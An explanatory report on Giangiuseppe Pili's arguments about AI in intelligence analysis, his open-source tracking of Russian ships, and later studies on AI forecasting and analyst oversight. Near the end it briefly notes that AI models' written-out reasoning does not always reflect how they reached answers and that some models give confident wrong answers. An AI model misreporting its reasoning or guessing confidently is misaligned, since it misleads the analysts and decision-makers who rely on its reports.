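# Giangiuseppe Pili, RUSI and artificial intelligence in intelligence analysis

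## Who is Giangiuseppe Pili, and what has he published with RUSI on AI?

Giangiuseppe Pili is a philosopher who teaches intelligence analysis at James Madison University in Virginia. He also does such analysis himself, using satellite images and other open material to follow Russian shipping. He was previously a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. His main text on artificial intelligence is a journal article, "Why HAL 9000 is not the future of intelligence analysis", which takes its title from the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024), a bibliographic index, lists it under *The Journal of Intelligence, Conflict and Warfare* in 2021, so it is not a RUSI publication.

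Pili took his doctorate at Università Vita-Salute San Raffaele in Milan in 2017, according to James Madison University. His thesis was in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and covered groups as well as individuals. His RUSI profile describes the doctorate as logic and theory of knowledge applied to political institutions. Much of his later academic work applies the same methods to intelligence services. In the journal *Social Epistemology*, he analysed intelligence as a producer of knowledge, and he and Jules Gaspard of King's College London edited a special issue of *Intelligence and National Security* on the philosophy of intelligence. RUSI also credits him with seven books in Italian, on subjects including war and chess.

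Accounts of his time at RUSI differ. RUSI describes him as a former research fellow in open-source intelligence and a current associate fellow in proliferation and nuclear policy. James Madison University puts both roles before his appointment there. NATO Defence College's profile, *Giangiuseppe Pili*, also lists the associate fellowship as current, alongside his James Madison post. An author biography in the shipping magazine The Maritime Executive, *Giangiuseppe Pili, Alessio Armenzoni and Gary Kessler*, places the associate fellowship in RUSI's open-source group. All four biographies are undated, and none gives start or end years for his RUSI roles. Pili most likely left the research fellowship, moved to Virginia and kept a looser affiliation with RUSI.

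### Intelligence analysis and open sources

A head of government cannot personally watch a foreign missile site or sit in on another cabinet's deliberations. In *ai and expertise*, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin defines intelligence as the delegation of that work to a service, in order to reduce the decision-maker's uncertainty. Martin divides the work into sensing, or collection, and sense-making, or analysis. Officers collect material by recruiting sources, photographing missile sites and intercepting messages. According to *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, analysts then look for patterns in the material, form hypotheses, weigh rival interpretations and decide how much confidence a judgement deserves.

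Suppose a satellite photographs two tankers lying side by side off Malta. The photograph is collected information. An analyst still has to infer whether oil is passing between the ships, who owns the oil and whether the transfer breaks sanctions. The analyst usually draws on several kinds of evidence and has to tell the reader how firm the inference is.

The tanker photograph would count as geospatial intelligence, which draws on satellite images, maps and location data. If anyone could buy or download it, it would also count as open-source intelligence (OSINT), which draws on any publicly or commercially available material, including news, social media and ship-tracking data. Pili describes how the two came together in *Magis homines movet umbra, quam res*, a short article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank on the Baltic Sea region. During the Cold War, satellites were used for Earth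 monitoring and early warning. Today the European Space Agency releases free medium-resolution images daily, and newspapers and independent analysts work with them.

How much this changes is disputed. Pili told *Wired* that militaries had used open sources for years, and that the big change was the ability to fuse different sources into one realistic picture. He said analysis had also become faster. RUSI's *Their Photos Were Posted Online. Then They Were Bombed* reproduces these remarks. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi see an evolution of traditional practice and deny that open data is revolutionising or democratising intelligence. Pili agrees about the long history but gives more weight to wider access, citing open-source analysts who tracked illicit movements of oil and weapons between North Korea and Russia. Their work shows that outsiders can produce valuable findings, but not that they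 can match a state, which has secret sources as well as the same open material.

### The RUSI record

A RUSI commentary is a short signed piece on current events. According to *Publications*, RUSI's guide to its output, RUSI experts, associates and guest contributors write these commentaries, which are separate from the institute's longer research papers. Pili could therefore have written one at any stage of his career. A recent example on AI is George Balston's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), a ten-minute read about AI models that operate beyond their developers' control once released. Balston urges the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to such models.

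Searches that paired Pili's name with terms for AI, ships, satellites, Ukraine and nuclear weapons found no RUSI commentary by him on AI. Such commentary may still exist, because the searches did not cover his personal website or a full list of his RUSI publications, and James Madison University lists RUSI among the institutions for which he has published open-source reports. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and National Security*, RUSI's overview of its AI work, names fourteen experts and fellows. Pili is not among them, but neither is Balston, so Pili's absence does not settle the matter.

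Pili wrote "NATO's Evolving Landscape in Open Source Intelligence" with Fabrizio Minniti. It appeared in volume 170, issue 6/7 of the *RUSI Journal*, an academic periodical that Taylor & Francis publishes for the institute. They ask how NATO's doctrine on open sources fits into its joint intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance process, which links the collection of information to the needs of commanders. They also weigh the advantages of open sources against the difficulties of the information environment, and consider what NATO would need to develop to keep its lead in intelligence. RUSI's summary refers to an increasingly digitalised battlespace but does not mention AI.

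### Open-source work in other outlets

Most of Pili's traceable open-source work concerns ships and was published by organisations other than RUSI. The NATO Defence College published *Ghost Ship* in 2023 and lists it among the reports that he led, analysed or co-wrote. In December 2024 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council in Washington, published an article on Russia's shadow fleet, the tankers that carry Russian oil to evade sanctions. Pili wrote it with Gary Kessler, a researcher in maritime cybersecurity, and Alessio Armenzoni, a geospatial analyst.

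DFRLab's *Oil laundering at sea* (2024) examines ship-to-ship oil transfers, including some near Malta and near Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. The three authors infer from the choice of places that the operators know how to get the most out of such transfers. They track the trade with their own Methodology for Analyzing Russian Oil Naval Exchanges (MARINE), which they had set out in a conference paper. They hold that the task requires all-source intelligence, meaning analysis that combines every available kind of evidence, and considerable capacity to acquire and process data. They conclude that, with teamwork and in the right circumstances, sanctions evasion can be detected and stopped. Open-source analysts can help detect it, but stopping a tanker requires a government willing to act, and the authors saw no sign that the trade would soon end.

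The same three wrote "Russia's Shadow Fleet Tactics Exposed" for The Maritime Executive, on oil movements into four areas of the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Pili and Kessler also wrote for the magazine with Peter Boerstling, a student at James Madison University, about the "Syria Express", the Russian convoys that supply forces in Syria. The magazine's page *Peter Boerstling, Giangiuseppe Pili and Gary C. Kessler* lists Pili simply as a RUSI associate fellow.

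The Centrum Balticum article is broader. Pili argues there that the war in Ukraine changed how armies find and hit targets more than it changed their weapons. Drones, ground sensors and satellites feed data into shared platforms, so commanders can strike more precisely, assess the damage sooner and correct their fire faster. Tanks and artillery stayed much the same. Pili even says that neither side designed a new platform, which is too strong if Ukraine's naval drones count as platforms. He also argues that when a front line moves on a public map, it can change how people at home understand the war, and so what their governments do. On AI, Pili writes that the sensors produced more data than people could analyse, so machines were trained to process it.

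## Where does Pili think AI helps analysts, and where does it fail them?

Pili argued in *Why HAL 9000 Is Not the Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2021) that machines help analysts by working through large amounts of data, but that people still have to judge what the results mean and whether to believe them. He was then at the University of Calabria's Intelligence Lab, and chatbots built on large language models were not yet widely used. He also predicted that institutions will replace analysts with machines even where the analysts do the job better.

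### Analysis and uncertainty

For Pili, the goal of intelligence analysis is to synthesise reliable information so that a decision-maker can choose how to act when the future is uncertain. The analysis must arrive in time and in a form the reader can absorb. Pili compares a service that only collected data to a simple organism that reacts to its surroundings with no idea of a past or future.

Pili infers that intelligence analysis will survive, because any institution that tries to extend its power needs it. States have always needed it, and he cites Standard Oil as a company that did similar work for itself. This does not mean that human analysts will survive, because his definition requires a customer and a product but does not specify who or what makes the product. He accepts that a machine as reliable as a human mind would leave the analyst with little to do. He also accepts that analysis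 depends on data, and that without it little would remain besides the methods. His case for human analysts therefore depends on showing that machines cannot match them.

Part of that case rests on the nature of the opponent. Pili quotes William Odom, a former director of the US National Security Agency, who held that nobody can predict an adversary's exercise of free will. Analysts can use physics to calculate a ballistic missile's path, but not to predict whether a government will launch one. An opponent also fights back, so it may change course once it knows someone is watching.

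Pili also draws on the economist Ludwig von Mises, who separated the probability of classes of events from the understanding of unique ones. An insurer, for example, can estimate how many of ten thousand houses will burn down next year while knowing almost nothing about any one of them. A decision to invade a neighbour is a unique event, so the analyst has to reason from what is known about the motives, aims and means of the people involved. Pili concludes that machines can be better than analysts at calculating the chances of an event, but cannot outperform them in understanding reality.

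This is a good argument against the fictional HAL, whose boast of being incapable of error Pili uses as an epigraph, but a weaker one for human analysts. If free will prevents a machine from predicting what people will do, it prevents a human from doing so too, and Mises says in the passage that understanding also always rests on incomplete knowledge. Forecasts can be useful without being certain; a forecaster whose 70 per cent predictions come true seven times in ten helps a decision-maker a good deal. To favour human analysts, Pili must also assume that people grasp other people's motives better than machines can. That may be true, but testing it would mean comparing their forecasts, and he offers no such comparison.

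### The limits of the machines

Pili finds the term "artificial intelligence" vague and uses "efficient smart machines" instead. He means mechanisms that solve problems well within a fixed domain, using set inputs and rigid rules. Following the philosopher Luciano Floridi, he points out that a phone can beat its owner at chess without being intelligent. He wants to avoid both the "triumphalist" view that machines are nearly infallible and the "disenchanted" view that they are useless toys.

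Pili leaves machines a fairly large role. They can process quantities of data that would overwhelm a person, make clear what the data already contain, and calculate the odds of familiar kinds of event. The analyst can then treat those odds as one piece of evidence.

Several of the limits he lists were limits of 2021 technology. He wrote that machines could not reprogram themselves when their environment changed, and that even AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, needed thousands of games to correct a mistake. He also thought machines were far from actively mastering language, because they could handle only features that someone could code without grasping meaning or truth. Large language models have since made the claim about language hard to defend, at least as a claim about performance. Whether they grasp meaning is a separate question, which a customer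 who wants a reliable report may not need answered.

Pili's claim about synthesis is meant to be more fundamental. He says that machines are analytical in Kant's sense, meaning that they draw out what the data and rules already imply and add no new knowledge about the world, so their products are "logically trivial". This does not follow from his premises. A program that learns from past ship movements and predicts a new one is generalising, and its prediction can be wrong even if every past record was right, which could not happen with a strict deduction. Deduction can also tell people things they did not know, as a long mathematical proof does. And if applying methods to collected data yields nothing new, the objection also applies to human analysts, since Pili describes their work in much the same terms.

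Pili's account of how the machines behave has a related difficulty. He calls them deterministic, with a nature "entirely fixed and predictable" from their rules and inputs, but later warns that analysts may find their faults inscrutable. Both can be true only if "predictable" means predictable in principle, by someone able to follow every step of the calculation. An analyst with a deadline cannot do that, so the warning matters more in practice.

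### Who checks the machine?

Much of the article is a response to Nick Hare and Peter Coghill, who in 2016 expected the analyst to become a "curator" or "librarian". They thought software would filter, sort and summarise the data before anyone saw them, and analysts would consider the significance of the results from further away. The analyst's role would "fit around the machinery", as a fighter pilot's does.

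Pili argues that even if machines could do every analytical task, someone would still have to check their results and how they reached them. If a second machine does the checking, a third has to check the second, and so on without end. People must therefore either trust some machine blindly, which he rules out as irrational, or do the checking themselves.

Human analysts face the same regress, though, since someone has to check them too. Organisations stop it with second opinions and track records, and they could judge a machine by its track record as well. Pili's comparison with chess also does little to support his argument. He cites chess as a field where people check the machines' results, but chess programs now play far better than any person, and players mostly use them to find mistakes in their own play.

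A more modest version of the argument is more convincing. Pili imagines a database that lists Bach's music as Beethoven's. A machine that relied on it would keep attributing the pieces to Beethoven, and so would a second machine using the same database. Only someone with other evidence could spot the error, so Pili says that the checker should be a trained analyst with access to different materials and different rules of inference. This is sound advice, and it counts against Hare and Coghill's librarian if the librarian sees only what the software passes on. But the analyst in this example can catch the error because the evidence is independent, and a separate system with separate data would also provide some of that independence.

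Pili's other reason for keeping people in the process is political. He thinks that calling a state an opponent is a value judgement, since nature contains no enemies, and that nobody can reduce such judgements to rigid rules. It follows that people must choose the aims that intelligence serves, but not that they must carry out every stage of the analysis, because an elected government could name its opponents and leave a machine to study them. Pili could answer that values enter at every stage, for instance when an analyst decides which threat deserves attention. That is plausible, but he would need to show it for each stage.

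### Why institutions buy machines anyway

Even if all these arguments worked, Pili would not expect them to protect analysts' jobs. He asks whether a politician would choose to find a universal definition of peace or to develop a supergun. History suggests the gun, since the world has nuclear missiles but no shared definition of peace. Agreeing on peace means dealing with people's fears, hopes and arguments, whereas a weapon doesn't have to be persuaded. Engineers can also improve a weapon step by step, show the result to whoever paid for it, and leave unfinished work to their successors.

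Pili thinks intelligence services face a similar choice. Scholars still disagree about what analysts should learn and which skills matter most, and a good analyst's contribution is not always measurable, so software looks like the safer investment. Managers may come to rely on it before they know how to control it, and he expects tools to spread through the profession without clear direction.

The analogy makes the choice look starker than it is. Defining peace for the whole world is among the hardest political tasks, while governments already train analysts by the hundreds as ordinary work. Pili gives no figures comparing spending on software with spending on training, which would test the claim directly. Still, the incentive he describes is believable. It does not depend on what machines could do in 2021, and better machines would strengthen it.

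In one sentence of the article, though, Pili writes that the balance between analysts and tools "should favor the latter", meaning the tools. This is probably a slip, since he goes on to list what machines cannot do and ends with a call for responsible and active analysts. He may instead have been predicting that the balance will shift toward the tools.

Pili worries that people will lose the ability to overrule the machine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a technical error and did not report an attack. Pili doubts that a service could count on finding another Petrov, especially if its staff had too little experience to recognise a fault. He adds that politically slanted results would be harder to detect if they came from a machine, and that the technicians who run it are not usually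 in a position to judge. Petrov's case shows what a service would lose if nobody felt able to overrule the machine, though one case cannot show how often doing so helps.

Pili advises analysts to learn the new tools and to build some themselves. He does not think those who refuse will survive in the profession.

### The Sparta IV off Sardinia

Pili's ship-tracking suggests how analysts and AI might divide the work in practice. In *The Mysterious Stopover of Sparta IV Near Sardinia*, Pili and Boerstling (2026) examined a Russian freighter under sanctions that lingered off Sardinia in February 2026. They do not mention AI or sort their steps into human and machine work, so the division here is only an illustration.

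Most of the reconstruction is detection and matching. The ship left Baltiysk, on Russia's Baltic coast, on 31 December 2025. It declared Port Said in Egypt as its destination but arrived at Tartus in Syria on 19 January. A program comparing declared ports with actual ones would detect the mismatch. On the way back the ship turned north, reached the waters east of Sardinia on 3 February, and then sailed a long loop at a steady 10 to 11 knots with a Russian destroyer and a naval tanker. Software could flag the loop, and a search of old tracks could show that the ship had not come so close to that coast since at least 2018.

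On 9 February the ship's Automatic Identification System (AIS) signal, which broadcasts a vessel's position and course by radio, stopped at 7:22 UTC and resumed at 13:55. A gap of six and a half hours is easy to find but harder to explain, and Pili and Boerstling say only that the ship "possibly" switched the signal off. Likewise, records put the waves at about 2.5 metres, but deciding whether they forced the detour takes some knowledge of ships. Pili and Boerstling doubt it, because the convoy could have found easier waters further from NATO patrols.

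It remains unclear why the convoy was there. Several Italian military installations stand on that side of the island, and Italy sent frigates and aircraft to watch the ships. Pili and Boerstling think the Russians may have been studying how NATO would respond. They reason that the force was too small for a military escalation, and that vessels linked to Russia's shadow fleet have been implicated in intelligence operations before. They also allow that the ships may have been waiting for others or had a malfunction. Those explanations are still open, so their remark that "everything suggests" a limited monitoring operation is too strong. The steady speed counts against an engine failure, but a convoy waiting for another ship might well sail in such a loop.

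A satellite image can often show whether a detection was correct, but confirming the convoy's purpose would require seeing its orders, which outsiders are unlikely to do. Judgements about purpose are therefore hard to score, whether a person or a machine makes them. This makes it hard to build the track record that would justify trusting a machine with the task, or to prove that the human analyst does better. The case fits Pili's view that judging purpose takes a different kind of reasoning from detection, but it does not rule out a machine that could list the same explanations.

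Matching can sometimes provide much of the support for a judgement about purpose. In *Greyzone Lawfare*, a 2023 RUSI commentary that does not discuss AI, Pili, Jack Crawford and Nick Loxton studied the same ship's voyages between Tartus and the Russian port of Novorossiysk. Turkey had restricted the passage of military vessels through the Bosporus, and the ship's owner said that it carried commercial goods, but on its 2023 visits the ship docked only at naval terminals. A satellite image of Tartus from February 2022 appeared to show 17 vehicles of about 8 by 2.5 metres, consistent with the KAMAZ-5350, a Russian army truck. Pili and his co-authors calculated that the ship's container capacity equalled the volume of just over 18 such trucks, although comparing volumes ignores how trucks fit into a hold.

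They also found 292 hours without an AIS signal in August 2023, during which satellite images placed the ship in Tartus. They concluded that the ship was "likely" carrying military equipment. James Madison University's *Hunting the ghost ship* (2023) omitted that qualifier and credited the team with "confirming" that the vessel was posing as a civilian ship. The commentary's wording fits the evidence better, since trucks of similar size exist and no single measurement identifies the cargo.

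### Pili's later view

Pili returned to AI in slides for a 2024 maritime cybersecurity conference linked to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The slides set out MARINE, the method for tracking Russian oil. In *Fighting Shadows and Ghosts*, Pili, Armenzoni and Kessler call AI "powerful and useful" but not enough to replace an analyst. They expect it to be a "force multiplier", not a "game changer".

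MARINE has eight steps. The analyst searches AIS data for anomalies such as loitering or two ships sailing in parallel, checks for deception such as false positions, and identifies the vessels involved. The analyst then cross-checks identity, insurance and ownership, looks at oil prices for signs of a sanctions violation, and seeks satellite confirmation of the suspected transfer. A vessel goes on a blacklist only after a third party has validated the finding, and the analyst then repeats the process for other ships. The third-party check is close to what Pili asked for in 2021, though the slides do not require a person to perform it.

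James Madison University's *Oil, obfuscation and the open sea* (2024) says that analysts can apply MARINE to any vessel "without relying on potentially limited algorithms", and that it sorts ships into clean, seemingly compliant but suspect, and clearly involved in suspicious activity. After the paper came out, researchers approached the authors about building an algorithm, and the authors helped. The result was COSMOS, a proof-of-concept equation for detecting anomalies in ship-to-ship transfers. They intend to add it to existing monitoring software as a complement to MARINE.

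In their DFRLab article, the three authors similarly suggest that AI could help identify ships in remote-sensing data and send alerts about suspicious changes in AIS signals. Building a case against a single ship would still take intensive work, because investigators have to connect its movements with its management and the price of its oil. In his Centrum Balticum article on Ukraine, Pili also notes that AI is spreading into drones.

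These texts keep the main claim of 2021 but are less pessimistic. The slides describe the future analyst as an "orchestra director" with a suite of tools. In the HAL article, Pili had used almost the same image for Hare and Coghill's forecast that analysts would conduct an orchestra of instruments at some distance from the data. By 2024 he had adopted it himself. He still differs from them in insisting that only the human mind can see the forest for the trees, even after software has gathered the data, but he doesn't argue for this in the slides. He also leaves out the earlier fear that institutions would buy tools at the analysts' expense, and gives no reason to think that this pressure had eased.

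In James Madison University's *Beyond the classroom* (2025), Pili says his students learn to handle ambiguity and "make sense of partial information", which he calls the real work of intelligence. He does not say there whether a machine could learn to do this too, and none of these later texts discusses large language models.

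## How has Pili's argument been received, and does the evidence support it?

A few web searches found no published reply to Pili's HAL article, and only one text on AI by another author that cites him. That text, Ellison's *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), cites a different work, Pili's 2024 article "A new theory of surprise". Ellison uses it to support describing intelligence analysis as a "discipline of uncertainty", a field that has to reach judgements on incomplete evidence. A fuller search might find others, but it would still miss some of the debate, because American intelligence agencies discuss how fast to adopt generative AI largely in private, according to *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal.

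The work that bears most directly on Pili's claims was not written in reply to him, though one writer starts from a text he also uses, Joseph Gartin's 2019 article "The Future of Analysis". Pili quotes Gartin on how fluid the analyst's world had become, and ends by calling for active human analysts. Galascione (2023), in *An Inevitable Future?*, treats Gartin's picture of analysts with better computer tools as only a step towards the end of human intelligence analysis, which the subtitle announces.

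By late 2023 a more cautious position had become known as the "co-pilot" view. On this view, a language model summarises, drafts and looks for evidence against a judgement, while a trained analyst checks the sources and contributes an understanding of how people behave. The checking takes up some of the time the model saves. Pili's position in 2024 was close to this. He and his co-authors called AI a "force multiplier", a label also used in *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier* (Skiadas, 2025).

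### Do machines find anything new?

Ellison cites Pili only once, but also draws much the same distinction that Pili, drawing on Mises, made between classes of events and unique ones. Ellison points out that many intelligence questions concern events without precedent, or events so tied to one time and place that records from elsewhere are of little help. In these cases AI tools have little to learn from, and analysts need their traditional training in inference.

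Pili and Ellison differ over whether machines find anything new. Pili held that machines only draw out what the data already imply. Ellison separates "AI-facilitated" outputs, which an analyst could have produced with enough time, from "AI-generated" outputs, which come from patterns nobody knew were there. A count of ships in ten thousand satellite images would be AI-facilitated. Pili could call a hidden pattern "logically trivial", since it was already in the data, but the analyst would still learn something new from it.

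Ellison's distinction also affects how an analyst can check the result. A count of ships can be checked by recounting a sample by hand, but this does not work for a pattern that only the software could find. The analyst then has to ask what question the tool was built to answer, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and what its output represents, since an estimate of where a ship will go, for example, does not explain why it goes there.

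Ellison thinks analysts can learn to ask these questions without learning to build or run the tools, whereas Pili advises them to build some. Neither would leave the judgement to technicians, in Ellison's case because specialists may gain from overstating what their tools can do and are often too narrowly trained. Ellison's argument is plausible, but it relies mainly on three earlier reports and cites no trial in which trained analysts caught more errors than untrained ones.

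### The cost of leaving AI out

Pili worried mostly about services that rely too heavily on machines. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) also considered the risk of relying on them too little. Their study came from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). It was commissioned by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government.

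Between June 2023 and January 2024, the team reviewed the literature and spoke to 30 people, including analysts and other officials, in interviews and focus groups. They also ran an election-security exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to invented outputs from a machine-learning system.

British standards require intelligence assessments to be comprehensive. Hughes and colleagues argue that AI can find patterns in more data than any analyst could read, so a service that refuses to use it risks falling short of this standard. One participant warned of "intelligence failure". Hughes and colleagues also draw on a 2020 RUSI review of AI and national security by Alexander Babuta, Marion Oswald and Ardi Janjeva, which recommended AI for processing language, sound and video and for filtering bulk data. Its third priority, analysing individuals' behaviour, goes beyond the role Pili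 gave machines a year later.

Using AI creates new problems. Its outputs are probabilities, its training data may be skewed, and errors can build up when one model feeds another. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data diverged from their training data. A model tuned to familiar patterns may also search the same data repeatedly while the relevant information lies elsewhere. Analysts who check every output by hand may lose the time they gained, which is a problem for Pili's remedy because it depends on a trained analyst checking the results.

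Hughes and colleagues propose formal accreditation for AI systems, continuous monitoring, and a confidence rating based on a model's past accuracy and consistency. These measures would give an intelligence service a record that could end the regress Pili describes, in which machines check machines. People would still have a role, as participants expected evidence people could interpret before a high-stakes decision was based on an opaque model.

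In the exercise, officials were generally more confident that AI could identify an event than that it could determine its cause. They would let its output start an investigation but would not take high-stakes action on the output alone. This resembles Pili's distinction between calculation and understanding. But the exercise measured trust in fictitious outputs, so it cannot show that AI is actually worse at finding causes.

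The same officials scrutinised the AI outputs much more closely than they would other intelligence, which counts against Pili's view that people tend to overestimate machines. This evidence is limited because, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, people may behave differently when researchers are watching. Pili was also worried about the managers who choose between software and staff. The caution may not last, since Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar.

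### Predicting an opponent

The state of forecasting in early 2025 gave some support to Pili's claim that machines cannot foresee an adversary's free choices. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025), Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises. They reviewed three years of literature, examined commercial tools and interviewed people in government, universities and industry. The study was a joint project of CETaS and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation.

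They identified two main obstacles. The first is a shortage of data. A cyclone is an extreme version of an ordinary storm, and forecasters have records of many storms. Wars and coups are rarer and less alike, and in some regions nobody collects the relevant information. The second is that individuals can act on impulse or conceal their intentions. Even good secret sources may not reveal what a leader will do, and a model could hardly have identified in advance the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring.

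How far ahead the systems could forecast depended on the question. Some models score a country's risk of instability up to two years ahead, but few policymakers need a model to know that Niger is less stable than Denmark. For an expected event with good data, such as an election, models could help forecast the outcome weeks or months ahead. Models that predict where something will happen often covered no more than the next week, and only in closely watched places such as Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait.

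Balakrishnan and colleagues mention the company Rhombus Power, whose AI reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Raven Sentry, a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks. These two cases do not show that AI prediction is reliable, but they are in tension with Pili's statement that understanding new variations of reality is "completely impossible for machines". He could reply that the systems predicted without understanding, though that distinction might not matter to a government that received the warning in time.

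Balakrishnan and colleagues compare the realistic aim to forecasting a forest fire, where analysts can track the dry wood and predict the fire's path without knowing when someone will strike the match. Pili could accept that, but he would be less likely to accept their longer-term ambition. They hope to use data on tens of thousands of events to build a "standard model of conflict" that would explain conflict as confidently as physics explains atoms. Pili thinks physics is the wrong comparison because an enemy fights back. The study sets out how to work toward such a model but cannot yet show that one is possible. It also describes the systems of April 2025, which Balakrishnan and colleagues expected to improve quickly.

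Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that even much more capable AI would not solve the problem. Brenner notes that governments react to one another's moves, unlike the rain, which falls whether or not anyone carries an umbrella. Rival states would also use AI systems against each other. And a machine that thought like a person would have biases and a point of view of its own, so events could still surprise it. This argument does not depend on machines being rigid or bad at language, so progress since 2021 has weakened it less than Pili's.

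The historical cases in Brenner's article, though, are all failures by people. In 1962 the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. In 1973 Israel's military intelligence chief was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. Brenner thinks a system trained on historical data would tend to make the same mistake as the CIA analysts. That may be so, but the analysts made it without such a system. These cases are good evidence that better technology will not put an end to surprises. They give little support to Pili's further claim that people understand an opponent better than machines do, and Brenner does not compare the two on the same questions.

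### Keeping the skill to check

Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a risk similar to the one behind Pili's Petrov example. In this study for the US Air Force, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined how the service combines information from different sources to find and track targets. They advise it to plan against a "potential atrophy" of sense-making skills as it adopts AI, perhaps by developing datasets on which analysts can train. They warn of a possible loss of skills but don't measure one, so the study gives Pili's worry some support without confirming it.

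They also think analysts can anticipate many failures if they understand the limits of a system's training data. In Pili's Bach example, an analyst who knew that the attributions were unreliable would know when to look elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues are less reassuring, noting that judging whether an AI answer is relevant depends on the analyst knowing the subject better than the system does, which nobody can guarantee. This will presumably become harder as the systems improve.

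Warren and colleagues offer a practical response to Pili's fear that software will spread through the profession without direction. They urge the Air Force to take "tool fatigue" among its staff seriously and to favour tools that fit existing work and need less training. They also see a continuing role for expert systems, an older form of AI that applies rules written by people. Such rules are usually easier to inspect than a neural network, which would suit Pili's wish for tools that analysts can question.

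### The 2021 claims in late 2026

Pili wrote that humans are the only entity on Earth able to understand what a number is, and that they must therefore judge whether machines can compute. Recent mathematics counts against that conclusion, whether or not machines understand numbers. AI systems can now write original proofs, and some of these can be checked by Lean, a program that tests each step against fixed rules.

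The program does most of the checking for such proofs. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they do not have to follow every step. Intelligence analysis has no equivalent of Lean. No set of rules can settle why the Russian convoy was off Sardinia, so an independent analyst with separate evidence remains useful.

Pili also took from the computing pioneer Alan Turing the point that people cannot trust a machine if they have no access to its procedures. Many current models write out some of their reasoning, which a reviewer can read, but this text does not always accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Pili's warning about faults that people cannot understand has held up better than his description of machines as fixed and predictable.

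Leading models also differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with its AA-Omniscience test. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

A rate of 60 per cent would mean that a model gave false answers to 60 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that 60 per cent of all its answers were false. If a model with that rate answered 80 out of 100 questions correctly, it would answer 12 of the other 20 wrongly and decline 8. A model with a rate of 20 per cent that answered only 30 correctly would give 14 false answers, two more than the first model.

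The rate still matters to an analyst, who has to tell the reader how firm a judgement is and may not notice a confident guess. The large differences between models also suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers build a model. Pili's single category of "efficient smart machines" does not account for these differences. Brenner similarly complains about people who discuss AI as if it were a "Single Thing".

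But the test covers facts that someone already knows, and analysts often work on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* opens with a line from Thucydides about the wide influence of the "incalculable element in the future". A model that always declined to answer would have a hallucination rate of zero and be useless to a decision-maker. The rate does not measure whether a model can put a sensible probability on an invasion or notice that a source is lying. A closer test of Pili's claim would give analysts and models the same incomplete file, including some material planted by an opponent, and score their forecasts once the outcome was known.
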